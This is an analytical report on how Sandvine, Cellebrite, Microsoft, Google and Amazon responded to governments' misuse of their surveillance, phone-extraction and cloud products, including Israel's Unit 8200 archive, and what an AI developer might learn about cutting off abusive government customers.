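Paragon approved Italy as a democracy and then had to drop it because of what Italian agencies did. Two other suppliers took different approaches. Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment that inspects internet traffic, gave up every customer in dozens of countries. Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools copy the contents of phones, has also left some countries, but in Serbia it cut off only the customers involved in reported abuse.

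### Sandvine in Belarus and Egypt

Sandvine sold deep packet inspection equipment, which sits on an internet provider's network, identifies the website or application that traffic belongs to, and can block or redirect it. Providers use it to keep networks running smoothly and to stop malware. Governments can also use it to block a news site or to send one person's browser to a page that installs spyware.

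Sandvine's customer in Belarus was the National Traffic Exchange Center. Sandvine (2020) said it had licensed the technology to keep the internet open and free of malware, then discovered that someone had altered it to disrupt the internet during that year's election. The company demanded its equipment back and was repeating the demand by late September, but it had no evident way to enforce it.

The misuse in Egypt affected the press more directly. *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026), a joint letter from the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other organisations, cites research by the Egyptian group Masaar and Citizen Lab that traced mass censorship to the company's equipment. The targets included more than a hundred independent news sites. The US government said the products had also helped target activists and dissidents with spyware.

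Sandvine later admitted that its response to reports of misuse had been "insufficient". It had relied on legal and technical measures against individual abuses, and concluded only after the United States blacklisted it that it needed to leave the markets where they happened.

### The US blacklisting

The US Commerce Department put Sandvine on its Entity List in February 2024. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on the list, and the department would probably have refused one for Sandvine, according to CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms*. Sandvine lost access to crucial American components and struggled to win new clients (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

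New investors took over that summer. In September, Sandvine announced that it had left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more, and that its chief executive would step down. The Commerce Department removed the company from the Entity List on 21 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024) cites the departures, an internal committee to vet business decisions, human rights experts in the leadership, closer monitoring of the remaining customers, and a share of profits set aside to protect rights. The Commerce and State Departments said they would watch whether Sandvine kept its promises.

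A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the list by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, which gave Sandvine a strong reason to offer more than a promise to behave better. The listing changed the company's business in eight months, after reports of abuse had failed to do so for years.

An AI developer should not expect similar outside pressure. The list worked on Sandvine because Sandvine, a Canadian company, needed American parts. It could work on a foreign developer that depends on American chips, but it is poorly suited to disciplining an American developer that sells from the United States. It also depends on an administration that wants to punish abuses abroad, and the State Department has since closed most of its human rights bureau.

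### Where Sandvine drew the line

Sandvine decided to leave every country that the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2023 Democracy Index classed as "non-democratic", along with others where the company thought the threat to digital rights was too high. Its September 2024 announcement, now on the AppLogic Networks website, also cited the State Department's human rights reports, Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index and Freedom House's internet freedom scores.

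Sandvine's term "non-democratic" is not a category in the Democracy Index, which sorts countries into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes. AppLogic Networks (2026), the business that emerged from Sandvine in March 2025, wrote that it avoids countries that leading indices deem "authoritarian". It is unclear from either statement how the company treats hybrid regimes, such as Turkey in the 2023 index, and a declining democracy may well spend years in that category.

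Sandvine also used a single year's ratings to decide which countries to leave. Neither the announcement nor the 2026 letter commits the company to do so again when new ratings appear. The company does promise to monitor its remaining customers for misuse, and it says its checks have led it to turn down some sales. Whether it leaves a country that becomes less democratic after 2023 therefore depends on the company's judgment, as it did before the list existed.

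Sandvine was due to stop serving the Egyptian government on 31 March 2025, and its other Egyptian customers and the remaining countries on 31 December. Until then, it kept the right to act on breaches of its licence. The company staged its exit to avoid cutting off the millions of people whose internet providers used its equipment, which is a good reason. But the Egyptian government, whose conduct had caused the blacklisting, still got about six months' notice.

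### What Sandvine left behind in Egypt

AppLogic Networks announced in January 2026 that Sandvine had completed its departures. The eleven organisations that wrote the joint letter in February wanted proof and asked what had happened to the equipment. They pointed out that Egypt was still blocking at least 630 websites, including Zawia3, an independent outlet blocked on 20 February 2025.

The blocked sites are weak evidence that Sandvine's products are still in use in Egypt. Egypt blocked Zawia3 five weeks before the government's service was due to end, and the total number of blocked sites does not show whose equipment blocks them. The company replied that neither AppLogic Networks nor Sandvine does business in Egypt or "owns any hardware in that country", but that would be true even if an Egyptian customer had bought the equipment outright and was still running it.

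The company also wrote that customers need a licence for the blocking and redirecting functions. It did not say whether those licences expired when the service ended, and confirming that they did would have settled much of the argument. It invited anyone with evidence of misuse to report it, but the staff of a blocked news site can hardly inspect the provider's equipment, even if they can tell that readers cannot reach the site. The company says its products now mark redirected traffic wherever possible, which should help outside researchers with future cases.

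The two sides also disagree about remedy. The company promised 1 percent of its yearly profits, or at least $25,000, to groups that protect rights. Its first donation went to a global organisation that it did not name. The letter's signatories, some of whom run sites that Egypt blocks, doubted that any of the money had reached Egyptian groups.

### Cellebrite's withdrawals from countries

Cellebrite's main product, the Universal Forensic Extraction Device (UFED), lets police copy data from a phone they have seized, and can sometimes get past the passcode. In *Response Requested*, Gee (2026), the company's chief marketing officer, stresses that investigators use it after an event, on lawfully seized devices, and that it is not spyware. He says it is used in nearly three million investigations a year.

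In 2020 Cellebrite said it would stop selling to Hong Kong and China, after reports that Hong Kong police had used its tools on detained protesters' phones. In March 2021 it said the same about Russia and Belarus. Cellebrite (2021) described this as part of its regular compliance reviews. But six months earlier, the Israeli lawyer Eitay Mack had petitioned a Tel Aviv court over sales to Russia's Investigative Committee, which prosecutes opposition figures. The committee had used the tools more than 26,000 times, according to Access Now's *Russia used Cellebrite tool to jail activist* (2026).

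Cellebrite also left Bangladesh in 2021. It had sold to the country's Rapid Action Battalion, a unit accused of torture and killings. Access Now had campaigned against the company's Nasdaq listing. Each of these departures followed bad publicity.

Cellebrite's departures may have been less reactive. Cellebrite (2024) said it had voluntarily stopped selling in more than 60 countries since 2020. It reviews each country yearly, and sooner when politics shift, using indices of democracy, human rights and the rule of law. That is a better rule for a backsliding country than NSO's, which depends on changes to the customer relationship. But Cellebrite's published no-sale list has only seven places: Bangladesh, Belarus, China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia and Venezuela. Outsiders can't tell whether the other countries lost access because of the reviews, or whether they were ever important customers.

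### Stopping the customers concerned in Serbia

In February 2024, Serbian police took Slaviša Milanov, a local journalist, to a station after what looked like a routine traffic stop and asked him to leave his phone at reception. When he got it back, mobile data and wi-fi were turned off. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (December 2024) found traces of a Cellebrite product on the phone. After unlocking it, the authorities had installed NoviSpy, spyware that was later found on Serbian activists' phones.

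Cellebrite said on 16 December that it was investigating and might end its relationship with the agencies involved, but it did not announce a suspension in the meantime. On 25 December, police held a student activist who had tried to attend a ruling party rally. According to SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025), Amnesty International later found that someone had used Cellebrite's tool on his phone too. Amnesty found at least two further cases.

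On 25 February 2025, ten weeks after Amnesty's report, Cellebrite announced that it had decided to stop the use of its products "by the relevant customers at this time". Suspending those customers during the investigation, as the State Department's 2020 guidance recommends after a credible and significant complaint, might have protected the student. Paragon reportedly suspended Italy as a customer the day its targets went public.

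The decision was still unusually open for this industry, and it let Cellebrite keep any Serbian customers it had no complaint about. But it was vague. Cellebrite did not name the customers it had stopped serving, and it would not say whether the stop was permanent or how a customer could return, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cellebrite suspends Serbia as a customer*. Amnesty International proposed ending exports of such tools to Serbia until it has effective, independent oversight of surveillance. If Cellebrite had publicly adopted a similar condition, the Serbian police would have had a reason to support reform.

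### Jordan and Kenya

Cellebrite has responded differently to allegations since then. Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril* (2026) documents seven cases in Jordan between late 2023 and mid-2025, four from traces on phones and three from court files. The targets included activists and a journalist, many of them involved in protests over Gaza. In one case, police needed to know only whether a phone was logged in to a particular Facebook account, but they copied all the phone's data. Cellebrite's public relations firm replied that, as a matter of policy, "we do not comment on specifics".

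In February 2026 Citizen Lab reported that Kenyan authorities had used Cellebrite on the phone of Boniface Mwangi, an activist and politician, after arresting him. The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Finds Cellebrite Tool Used* (2026) says the tool could have given them everything on the phone, including messages and passwords. Franceschi-Bicchierai's *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools* (2026) reports that Cellebrite dismissed the allegations from both countries and would not commit to investigating them. In *Alleged abuse of Cellebrite's forensic extraction technology against Kenyan activist* (2026), the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked the company what an allegation must contain before the company will investigate. By June, Citizen Lab had seen no sign that Cellebrite had cancelled either country's contracts.

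The licence may explain part of the difference. Law Insider's *Common use of Invocation of Disabling Code Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause that lets Cellebrite disable its software without the customer's consent if it reasonably believes that someone is using it "in violation of Laws". The clause also covers court orders, use outside the licence and long-overdue invoices. Secretly planting spyware on a journalist's phone is hard to present as lawful evidence-gathering. Jordanian police, by contrast, submitted their Cellebrite reports to court in prosecutions under the country's 2023 Cybercrime Law. That use may not breach the contract unless Cellebrite reads "Laws" to include the human rights treaties Jordan has ratified. An "all lawful uses" clause could likewise permit abuses that are legal under a country's own laws.

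### What happens to units already sold

Cutting off a customer does not necessarily stop the product from working.

| Measure | Effect on a unit the customer already has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ending sales | None | The customer may buy more through resellers |
| Ending updates | It still opens the phones it could open before, but fails on more and more new ones | It may take years to become useless |
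| Letting a time-limited licence expire | It stops working on the expiry date | The customer keeps it until then |
| Sending a command to disable it | It stops working at once | The command may never reach a unit kept offline |
| Taking the equipment back | The customer no longer has it | The customer has to cooperate |

Cellebrite's departure from Russia shows that ending updates can take a long time to stop a customer from using a tool. In May 2021, two months after the company announced it was leaving, Russian security services detained Andrey Pivovarov, the former director of the opposition group Open Russia. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist's Phone With Cellebrite* found that the authorities used a Cellebrite tool on his iPhone on or around 17 June, and a Russian forensic report confirms this. Experts searched his devices for political terms and the names of his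 associates, and a court later sentenced him to four years in prison.

Gee replied that Cellebrite had terminated its Russian licences, that any later use was "entirely unauthorized", and that the old units would now be incompatible with modern devices. The units may be incompatible today, but three months after the cut-off the authorities copied Pivovarov's phone, which was less than a year old. Access Now also cites official documents suggesting that the Investigative Committee was still using the devices in 2022. In 2024 the Russian rights group First Department suggested that officials may have gone on getting software updates for years, which could have kept the units compatible with newer phones.

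Cellebrite's statements about disabling its units are not quite consistent. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cellebrite responds to allegations it has not addressed transactions*, the company says it deactivated all units in China and Hong Kong when it stopped selling there. For Russia, it has claimed only to have terminated the licences, and Citizen Lab notes that its systems have historically had an offline mode. Access Now (2026) asked whether Cellebrite had ever used its disabling code on the Russian devices, and Gee's reply two days later did not address the question.

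Resellers also complicate the Chinese case. Cellebrite says that one reseller had confirmed destroying its units and that another was never authorised to sell its products, but authorities in Hong Kong reportedly kept getting tools and updates through resellers. Cellebrite now says it is moving every customer to a subscription, under which a device will "immediately stop working" when its licence expires. This is the most promising of its changes, because customers must renew to keep using the product and Cellebrite can end their access by refusing.

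Ending updates is a much weaker sanction against a government with an installed AI model than against one with a UFED. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that Cellebrite's tools exploit, so an old UFED gradually becomes less effective. Newspaper articles and private letters get no such fixes, so a model that can sort them into files on journalists today will do it just as well in five years. The expiring licence keys that the State Department recommended would work better, though even they may not stop a government with skilled engineers.

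### Choosing between the two methods

A supplier that excludes whole countries does not have to prove anything about an individual agency, which is an advantage when misuse of its product is hard to see. Sandvine did not need to show that each of its customers in 56 countries had censored someone, and it could tell them all the rule in advance. NSO's list of 58 excluded countries works in much the same way.

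But a country list can cut off too many customers or too few. Sandvine ended service to Egyptian customers outside the government along with the censors. The 2023 Democracy Index rated Jordan authoritarian, Kenya a hybrid regime and Serbia a flawed democracy, so Sandvine's rule would have excluded Jordan, left Kenya in doubt and kept Serbia despite the abuse there.

Stopping one agency avoids punishing the rest of the country, but Cellebrite's record shows that proof of abuse can take months or years to emerge. Milanov's case became public ten months after police stopped him. Pivovarov's phone was in official hands until 2023, and Citizen Lab did not examine it until 2025, four years after his arrest. Jordan had been using the tools since at least 2020. Researchers also found the same Cellebrite identifier on phones in Jordan and Russia, so it shows which company made the tool but not which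 customer used it. Citizen Lab wants Cellebrite to leave a signed, customer-specific identifier on each phone and log those identifiers in a record nobody can alter.

Outsiders would have even less evidence of misuse if the product were a language model. A UFED leaves traces on a phone that its owner may eventually get back, but a model that summarises intercepted letters leaves nothing with the people who wrote them. An AI developer that waits for a rights group to prove misuse, as Cellebrite did in Serbia, may never get that proof. A developer can realistically stop a single agency only if each agency has its own account and the developer, or an auditor, can examine how the agency has used it.

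A supplier can also combine the two methods. When a country's institutions decline, the supplier could require each agency there to show how it uses the product, and renew licences only for agencies that do. A weather service could easily do this, while a secret police unit would probably refuse, and the supplier could then let its licence lapse without having to prove abuse.

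## Microsoft, Google and Amazon as cloud suppliers to Israel

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's access to its cloud and explained how it had investigated an intelligence agency without opening the agency's files. Cellebrite, by contrast, published almost nothing about how it decided to stop serving some of its Serbian customers. Google and Amazon sell cloud services to the Israeli government under a contract that reportedly forbids them to cut off access as Microsoft did. The complaints against all three companies concern Israel's conduct in war and occupation, not a decline in its elections or courts.

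### Unit 8200 moves its recordings to Azure

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area within Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The magazine investigated with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, using leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with eleven Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources.

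Until then, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it regarded as suspects. With Azure, it could keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Other army units also used Azure, so not all of this belonged to Unit 8200. The Guardian later put the store of intercepted calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, in a report the Irish Examiner published as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

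Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza and that the recordings often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it looked in the recordings for "the excuse". Other sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by picking up people who talked about carrying out attacks.

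How much Microsoft knew about the surveillance of civilians is disputed. The leaked documents suggest that Unit 8200 told the company it planned to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including top secret material. In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily guess what the storage was for, because they knew that the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians.

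After the article came out, the military issued a broader denial than Microsoft, saying that the company was not storing or processing data for it and never had. Within two months, Microsoft's own records contradicted this.

### The review that found no breach

Microsoft had already investigated once, after employees protested and the press reported on the military's use of Azure and AI in Gaza. It ran an internal review and hired an outside firm to find more facts. In May 2025 it announced that these reviews, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the defence ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft (2025) admitted that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers, or what happened on Israel's government cloud, which other companies supply.

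Most of the recordings were on Microsoft's own servers in the Netherlands, where the company could see at least how much the customer stored and paid.

One likely reason for the failure is that the review depended on what employees chose to disclose. After the Guardian's article, senior executives faced the possibility that staff in Israel had concealed information when questioned. According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an assessment by the British human rights institute IHRB, "those who knew most told the least". Some of the engineers who built the system with Unit 8200 had served in the unit.

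In the first review, Microsoft also tried to establish whether its services had helped to kill people, which interviews and documents in a software company rarely show. The article of 6 August made claims that were much easier to check, because it identified a unit, a type of file, a country where the files were stored and an approximate starting date. Microsoft said that the article raised "additional and precise allegations". Nine days after it appeared, the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy.

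An AI developer that asks its country manager whether the government is misusing the model will probably get the same answer Microsoft got in May. It would learn more by asking which government accounts have grown fastest, who opened them and what the new users asked the engineers to build.

### Investigating without opening the files

Microsoft set two rules for the second review. It does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation. Nobody on the review, including the outside consultants, looked at the ministry's files.

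Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the first findings on 25 September 2025 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the investigators had worked from the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

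Such records can establish a good deal, but each kind has a gap:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Storage bills | How much an account holds, in which country and since when | Whether the files are phone calls, drone video or backups |
| Use of AI services | Which services the customer runs, such as translation, and how heavily | What it translates, and whose words they are |
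| Engineering hours and invoices | Which unit received help and what it wanted built | How the unit used the system afterwards |
| Staff emails and messages | What employees knew or guessed about the project | Anything they kept out of writing |

The records are more persuasive together. Thousands of terabytes of data could be almost anything, but if the same customer also uses speech or translation services heavily, and engineers' messages mention audio files and a shortage of space, the most likely explanation is a large archive of recordings. According to IHRB, the Guardian also alleged that Microsoft supplied military intelligence units with about 19,000 hours of engineering support, worth $10 million, during the war, which is enough work to have generated invoices.

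According to Microsoft's final report on the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company reviewed its decision with the ministry and gave officials a chance to show that they had used the disabled services within its terms. This put the burden of explanation on the ministry, the only party that could open the files, so Microsoft did not need to prove what they contained. Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer, and the report mentions no reversal. Other suppliers could give customers the same chance to explain, including suppliers that cannot read what a customer does with their products.

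The method is much weaker at establishing who suffered, because storage bills cannot identify anyone whose calls the unit kept or connect a recording with an arrest. Microsoft's findings would therefore be of little use to a Palestinian seeking compensation. Yet months of custom engineering look more like contributing to harm than merely being linked to it, so Microsoft may owe a remedy to the people whose calls were recorded. Microsoft describes its relationship with the ministry as "a standard commercial relationship", and its report offers them no remedy.

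Business records can't prove that a customer isn't misusing a service, because a careful agency could spread its storage over many accounts and not tell the supplier's engineers what it is for. Microsoft president Brad Smith acknowledged this limit when he thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from seeing.

The privacy rule had the awkward effect of protecting the secrecy of an archive of other people's private calls, but it is still sensible at the start of an investigation. Hospitals, banks and other governments also keep their files on Azure, and many would leave a supplier that opened customers' files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. In this case, Microsoft could act on its business records alone. When such records are not enough, a supplier needs an auditor that both sides have accepted in advance,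 and Paragon and Italy had no such auditor.

An AI developer has comparable records even if it deletes prompts quickly. It can record the number, size and timing of each account's requests, and keep customers' support messages. In the hypothetical interior ministry, the press unit would have appeared as a new account with heavy traffic. The developer could have asked the ministry to explain it without reading any of the files on journalists.

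### What the cut-off stopped

On 25 September Microsoft said it had disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, for a unit of the defence ministry. It did not name the unit, but the Guardian's sources identified it as Unit 8200. Microsoft kept its other business with the ministry and continued to protect Israel against cyberattacks.

By then, Unit 8200 appears to have already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the Irish Examiner. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the Guardian's request for comment. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli military officials who said the unit had expected the cut-off, backed up its data and lost no operational capability.

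Microsoft took seven weeks to act after the article, while its customer acted within days. Suspending the unit on 15 August, when the second review began, might already have been too late. Microsoft's best opportunity probably came earlier, when the reporters asked it for comment before publication. It would have been hard to defend cutting off an intelligence agency during a war because of journalists' questions, but Microsoft could have preserved every relevant business record that day without affecting the customer. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has since complained to Ireland's data protection regulator. It alleges that Microsoft's processing of the calls facilitated war crimes and that the company obscured evidence of illegal processing, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*.

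Rights groups also thought Microsoft had suspended too few services. In a letter published with Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), Amnesty International, Access Now and others asked it to suspend every activity that contributes to grave abuses by the military or other Israeli government bodies. Dozens of army units had bought Microsoft's cloud services, so the groups had reason to look beyond one unit.

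On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's part in Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care, prayer or family visits. The groups rely on records from a whistleblower inside Microsoft, which Amnesty's technical laboratory reviewed. They claim that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle the app's security monitoring and log-ins, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. A supplier reviewing its customers for surveillance might easily skip a permit app because it looks civilian, but people who depend on permits can hardly refuse to use it.

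### Changes at Microsoft Israel

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, would leave at the end of the month. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praised the subsidiary's growth under him and described his departure as the start of a new career in AI. In *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that a team from headquarters had gone to Israel to examine the sales department that dealt with the defence ministry. The team had summoned Haimovich over a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Globes also reported that several managers in the subsidiary's governance department had left. Microsoft would not comment on the report.

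Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* cites unnamed sources who gave much the same account of what the inquiry examined. Microsoft has published no findings about any individual, so it remains unproven that anyone misled headquarters.

Haimovich was known for selling to government, and Globes reports that Microsoft chose him partly to keep and expand that business after it lost a large state cloud contract. A country manager with that job has a strong reason not to ask what a valued customer is storing. The governance staff who should have asked worked in the same subsidiary. Microsoft has now moved supervision of the Israeli office from Dubai to its French office. This brings it closer to the European regulators whose rules Microsoft feared it had broken, but it won't help much if the French managers depend on the same local staff for information.

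### The measures of June 2026

Microsoft's final report announced five changes, partly on Covington's advice:

- stronger checks before it signs national security contracts
- a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its acceptable use and national security policies, and of how it applies them
- clearer guidance for employees on forbidden uses
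- a channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish

Microsoft's periodic reviews come closest to addressing changes in a government. The company says they will take account of "evolving scope of work or intervening events". It is also working on ways to follow developments in particular parts of the world, so that it can explain to customers how its principles apply to "new political circumstances". Its human rights team will re-examine what triggers heightened due diligence, including in conflict-affected and high-risk areas, where the Guiding Principles already call for it.

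Both phrases fit what happened. The scope of the work grew from what Microsoft calls a cybersecurity relationship to storing an intelligence agency's raw material. The war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 was an intervening event by any definition, and an intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that it increased the army's enthusiasm for storing Gaza's calls in the cloud. A review triggered by either change would have examined Unit 8200's accounts well before the Guardian did.

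The report does not specify the previous or planned triggers for a review, or how often reviews will happen. A customer therefore cannot tell whether a new surveillance law or the dismissal of a chief justice would prompt one. In the passage on political circumstances, Microsoft promises to help customers understand its principles but does not mention reconsidering whether to serve them. A government that is dismantling its courts probably already understands Microsoft's policy on mass surveillance, so explaining it is unlikely to help.

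Security clearances may turn out to be the most important issue, because an employee with an Israeli clearance might know exactly what a unit does with Azure and be legally barred from telling anyone in the United States. Microsoft gives no details, and nobody has shown that this happened with Unit 8200. But security-cleared staff, such as those OpenAI relies on in its work for the Department of War, are a safeguard only if the law lets them report what they see to someone who can act on it.

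### Employees and journalists as sources of warning

IHRB points out that journalism and the legal review that followed moved Microsoft to act, while criticism from its own staff had not. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid had demanded that the company end its ties with the Israeli military. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference, and in August protesters entered Smith's office. Microsoft fired some of those involved and police arrested others, about a dozen employees in all, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025).

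Most protesters probably had no access to the Unit 8200 project, so they could tell Microsoft that its staff were angry but not which account to examine. The Microsoft insiders who spoke to the reporters, and whoever leaked the documents, did know. Employees therefore supplied much of the evidence that changed the company's mind, but Microsoft received it through a newspaper.

A company that wants to hear employees' concerns about government customers directly has to make it safer to tell a manager than a reporter. Microsoft's usual rules against retaliation apply to its new reporting channel, Trusted Technology Review, but nobody outside the company can yet judge whether employees trust it. The channel would be more convincing if Microsoft published how many reports it received about government customers and how many led to a restriction.

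*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) profiles Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She was working on more efficient electricity grids when she began to object to Google's contract with Israel, and she helped to force the company to reverse its position on gagging former staff. Former employees can describe a project with less fear for their careers than current ones, so a developer that bars them from discussing its government work loses one of the easiest sources of warning in its due diligence.

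Outside reporting also depends on sources who are willing to talk. The Guardian and its partners had sources inside Unit 8200, but a supplier to a more repressive government could not count on journalists finding such sources.

### Project Nimbus

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because the ministry had accepted its standard terms. Google and Amazon reportedly cannot do the same. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. Breese writes that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular parts of the government.

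In October 2025 the same three news organisations published further details, based on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents that included a final version of the contract. According to The Wire's *No Restrictions and a Secret Wink*, a reprint of the investigation, the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when the use breaches their terms of service. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* quotes the Guardian as saying that this covers a range of government agencies, security services and military units. A supplier may therefore have an acceptable use policy that it has given up the power to enforce.

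The documents also describe what the reporters call a "winking mechanism". If a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israel's data and forbids the company to tell Israel, the company must reportedly pay the Israeli government an amount that indicates which country asked, as Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* explains. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

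Israeli officials had anticipated the kind of pressure that Microsoft later faced. According to +972 Magazine, the Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Nimbus addresses that concern by keeping the data in Israel. Unit 8200 kept most of its recordings in the Netherlands, which is why European regulators have now received complaints about Microsoft.

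Breese reports that Google told Time magazine its work with Israel is not aimed at secret or especially sensitive military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. This statement describes the contract's purpose, but not what Google would do if a military unit used the service for such tasks. If the reported terms are accurate, Google may be unable to do anything about it.

In November 2026, Amazon responded to a Guardian report that an Israeli military department had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. The department wanted to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, to recognise faces. The military had reportedly used Rekognition earlier in the war to look for hostages and suspects. An Amazon spokesperson said the company had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud and respected their privacy, according to The Jerusalem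 Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The military declined to discuss its contracts.

Microsoft's investigation makes that reply hard to accept as a complete answer. Microsoft could not see its customer's content either, but it found evidence in its own records within weeks. Amazon presumably bills for Rekognition and knows how heavily each account uses it. The Guardian's sources also say the military department told Amazon about the upload in early 2024. If so, Amazon already had the customer's description of the project and could have asked about it without opening any files.

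### Does another supplier simply step in?

A supplier under pressure to leave often argues that the customer will buy the same thing elsewhere. Of the cases so far, Israel's is about the best evidence for this argument. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon, and Globes reported in May 2026 that defence units had shifted a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Microsoft lost business and was left mainly with simple products such as office software, while Palestinians' calls were apparently no safer.

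Some of that evidence comes from military officials, who have a reason to exaggerate and are unlikely to announce that an American company damaged their intelligence work. Sariel went to Microsoft because the unit's own servers could not hold the recordings, and Microsoft's engineers spent months adapting Azure to the unit's needs. Copying the files takes days, but rebuilding a customised system on another company's cloud probably takes much longer. Nobody outside the military knows how much the unit lost in the meantime.

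The argument also depends on each supplier treating the others' behaviour as fixed. Amazon could say that Google would take the work if Amazon refused, and Google could say the same about Amazon. The Guiding Principles avoid this circularity because they focus on a company's own contribution to the harm. A firm whose engineers help build an archive of a population's phone calls is still involved in the harm, even if a competitor would have done the work.

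But the objection shows that one supplier can achieve little by withdrawing alone when its competitors have agreed not to restrict the same customer. Microsoft's final report mentions, without comment, press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Microsoft might have gained leverage by asking Google and Amazon to adopt the same ban on mass surveillance, though their Nimbus contract would probably have prevented them from enforcing it. Suppliers would have to agree on such limits before any of them signs a contract that prevents enforcement.

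How easily a customer can replace its supplier depends on the product. Storage is much the same from any large cloud company. Fewer companies sell the most capable language models, but a government can install a downloadable model that nobody can withdraw, and sorting letters about journalists may not require the best one. An AI developer that withdraws should expect to slow a determined ministry down, and perhaps to make the work more expensive. It can justify leaving because its own product and engineers no longer contribute to the work.

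### Should a company have this power over a state's security?

Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, sees Microsoft's decision as a sign that technology companies can now limit a state's surveillance by withdrawing the infrastructure it runs on. He thinks this can be useful because courts in many democracies defer to the government on national security. Unit 8200 had a strong incentive to collect more data after failing to prevent the Hamas attack, and he doubts that anyone inside the Israeli security establishment would have restrained it.

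Berger is also uneasy about the result. If Microsoft objects to surveillance that uses Azure, he asks, should it also worry about an agency's use of Word, Excel or Windows? He argues that a company that has agreed to hold a security agency's data must be extremely careful before cutting off access. A few more such decisions, he adds, may persuade states to stop relying on foreign suppliers. Israel's head of AI policy was already warning about that reliance in November 2026. Berger suggests that American lawmakers could consider whether the US government should have a say in these decisions, though he fears hasty restrictions on the companies.

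Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and decides what to sell. This is true, but refusing a customer is more serious when the company holds that customer's intelligence archive. A better defence is that Microsoft stopped only the use that broke its terms. It continued to protect Israel against cyberattacks and to sell ordinary software to the defence ministry. Switching off a service that warns people of incoming rockets would have been a different decision, even with the same evidence of abuse elsewhere in the army.

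The objection that companies are too powerful also fits badly with the objection that cutting off a customer achieves nothing. If Unit 8200 lost no capability, as the officials claimed, Microsoft did not endanger Israel's security. If it did lose capability, another supplier could not simply replace Microsoft. Critics can reasonably raise the two objections about different cases, but in this case each weakens the other.

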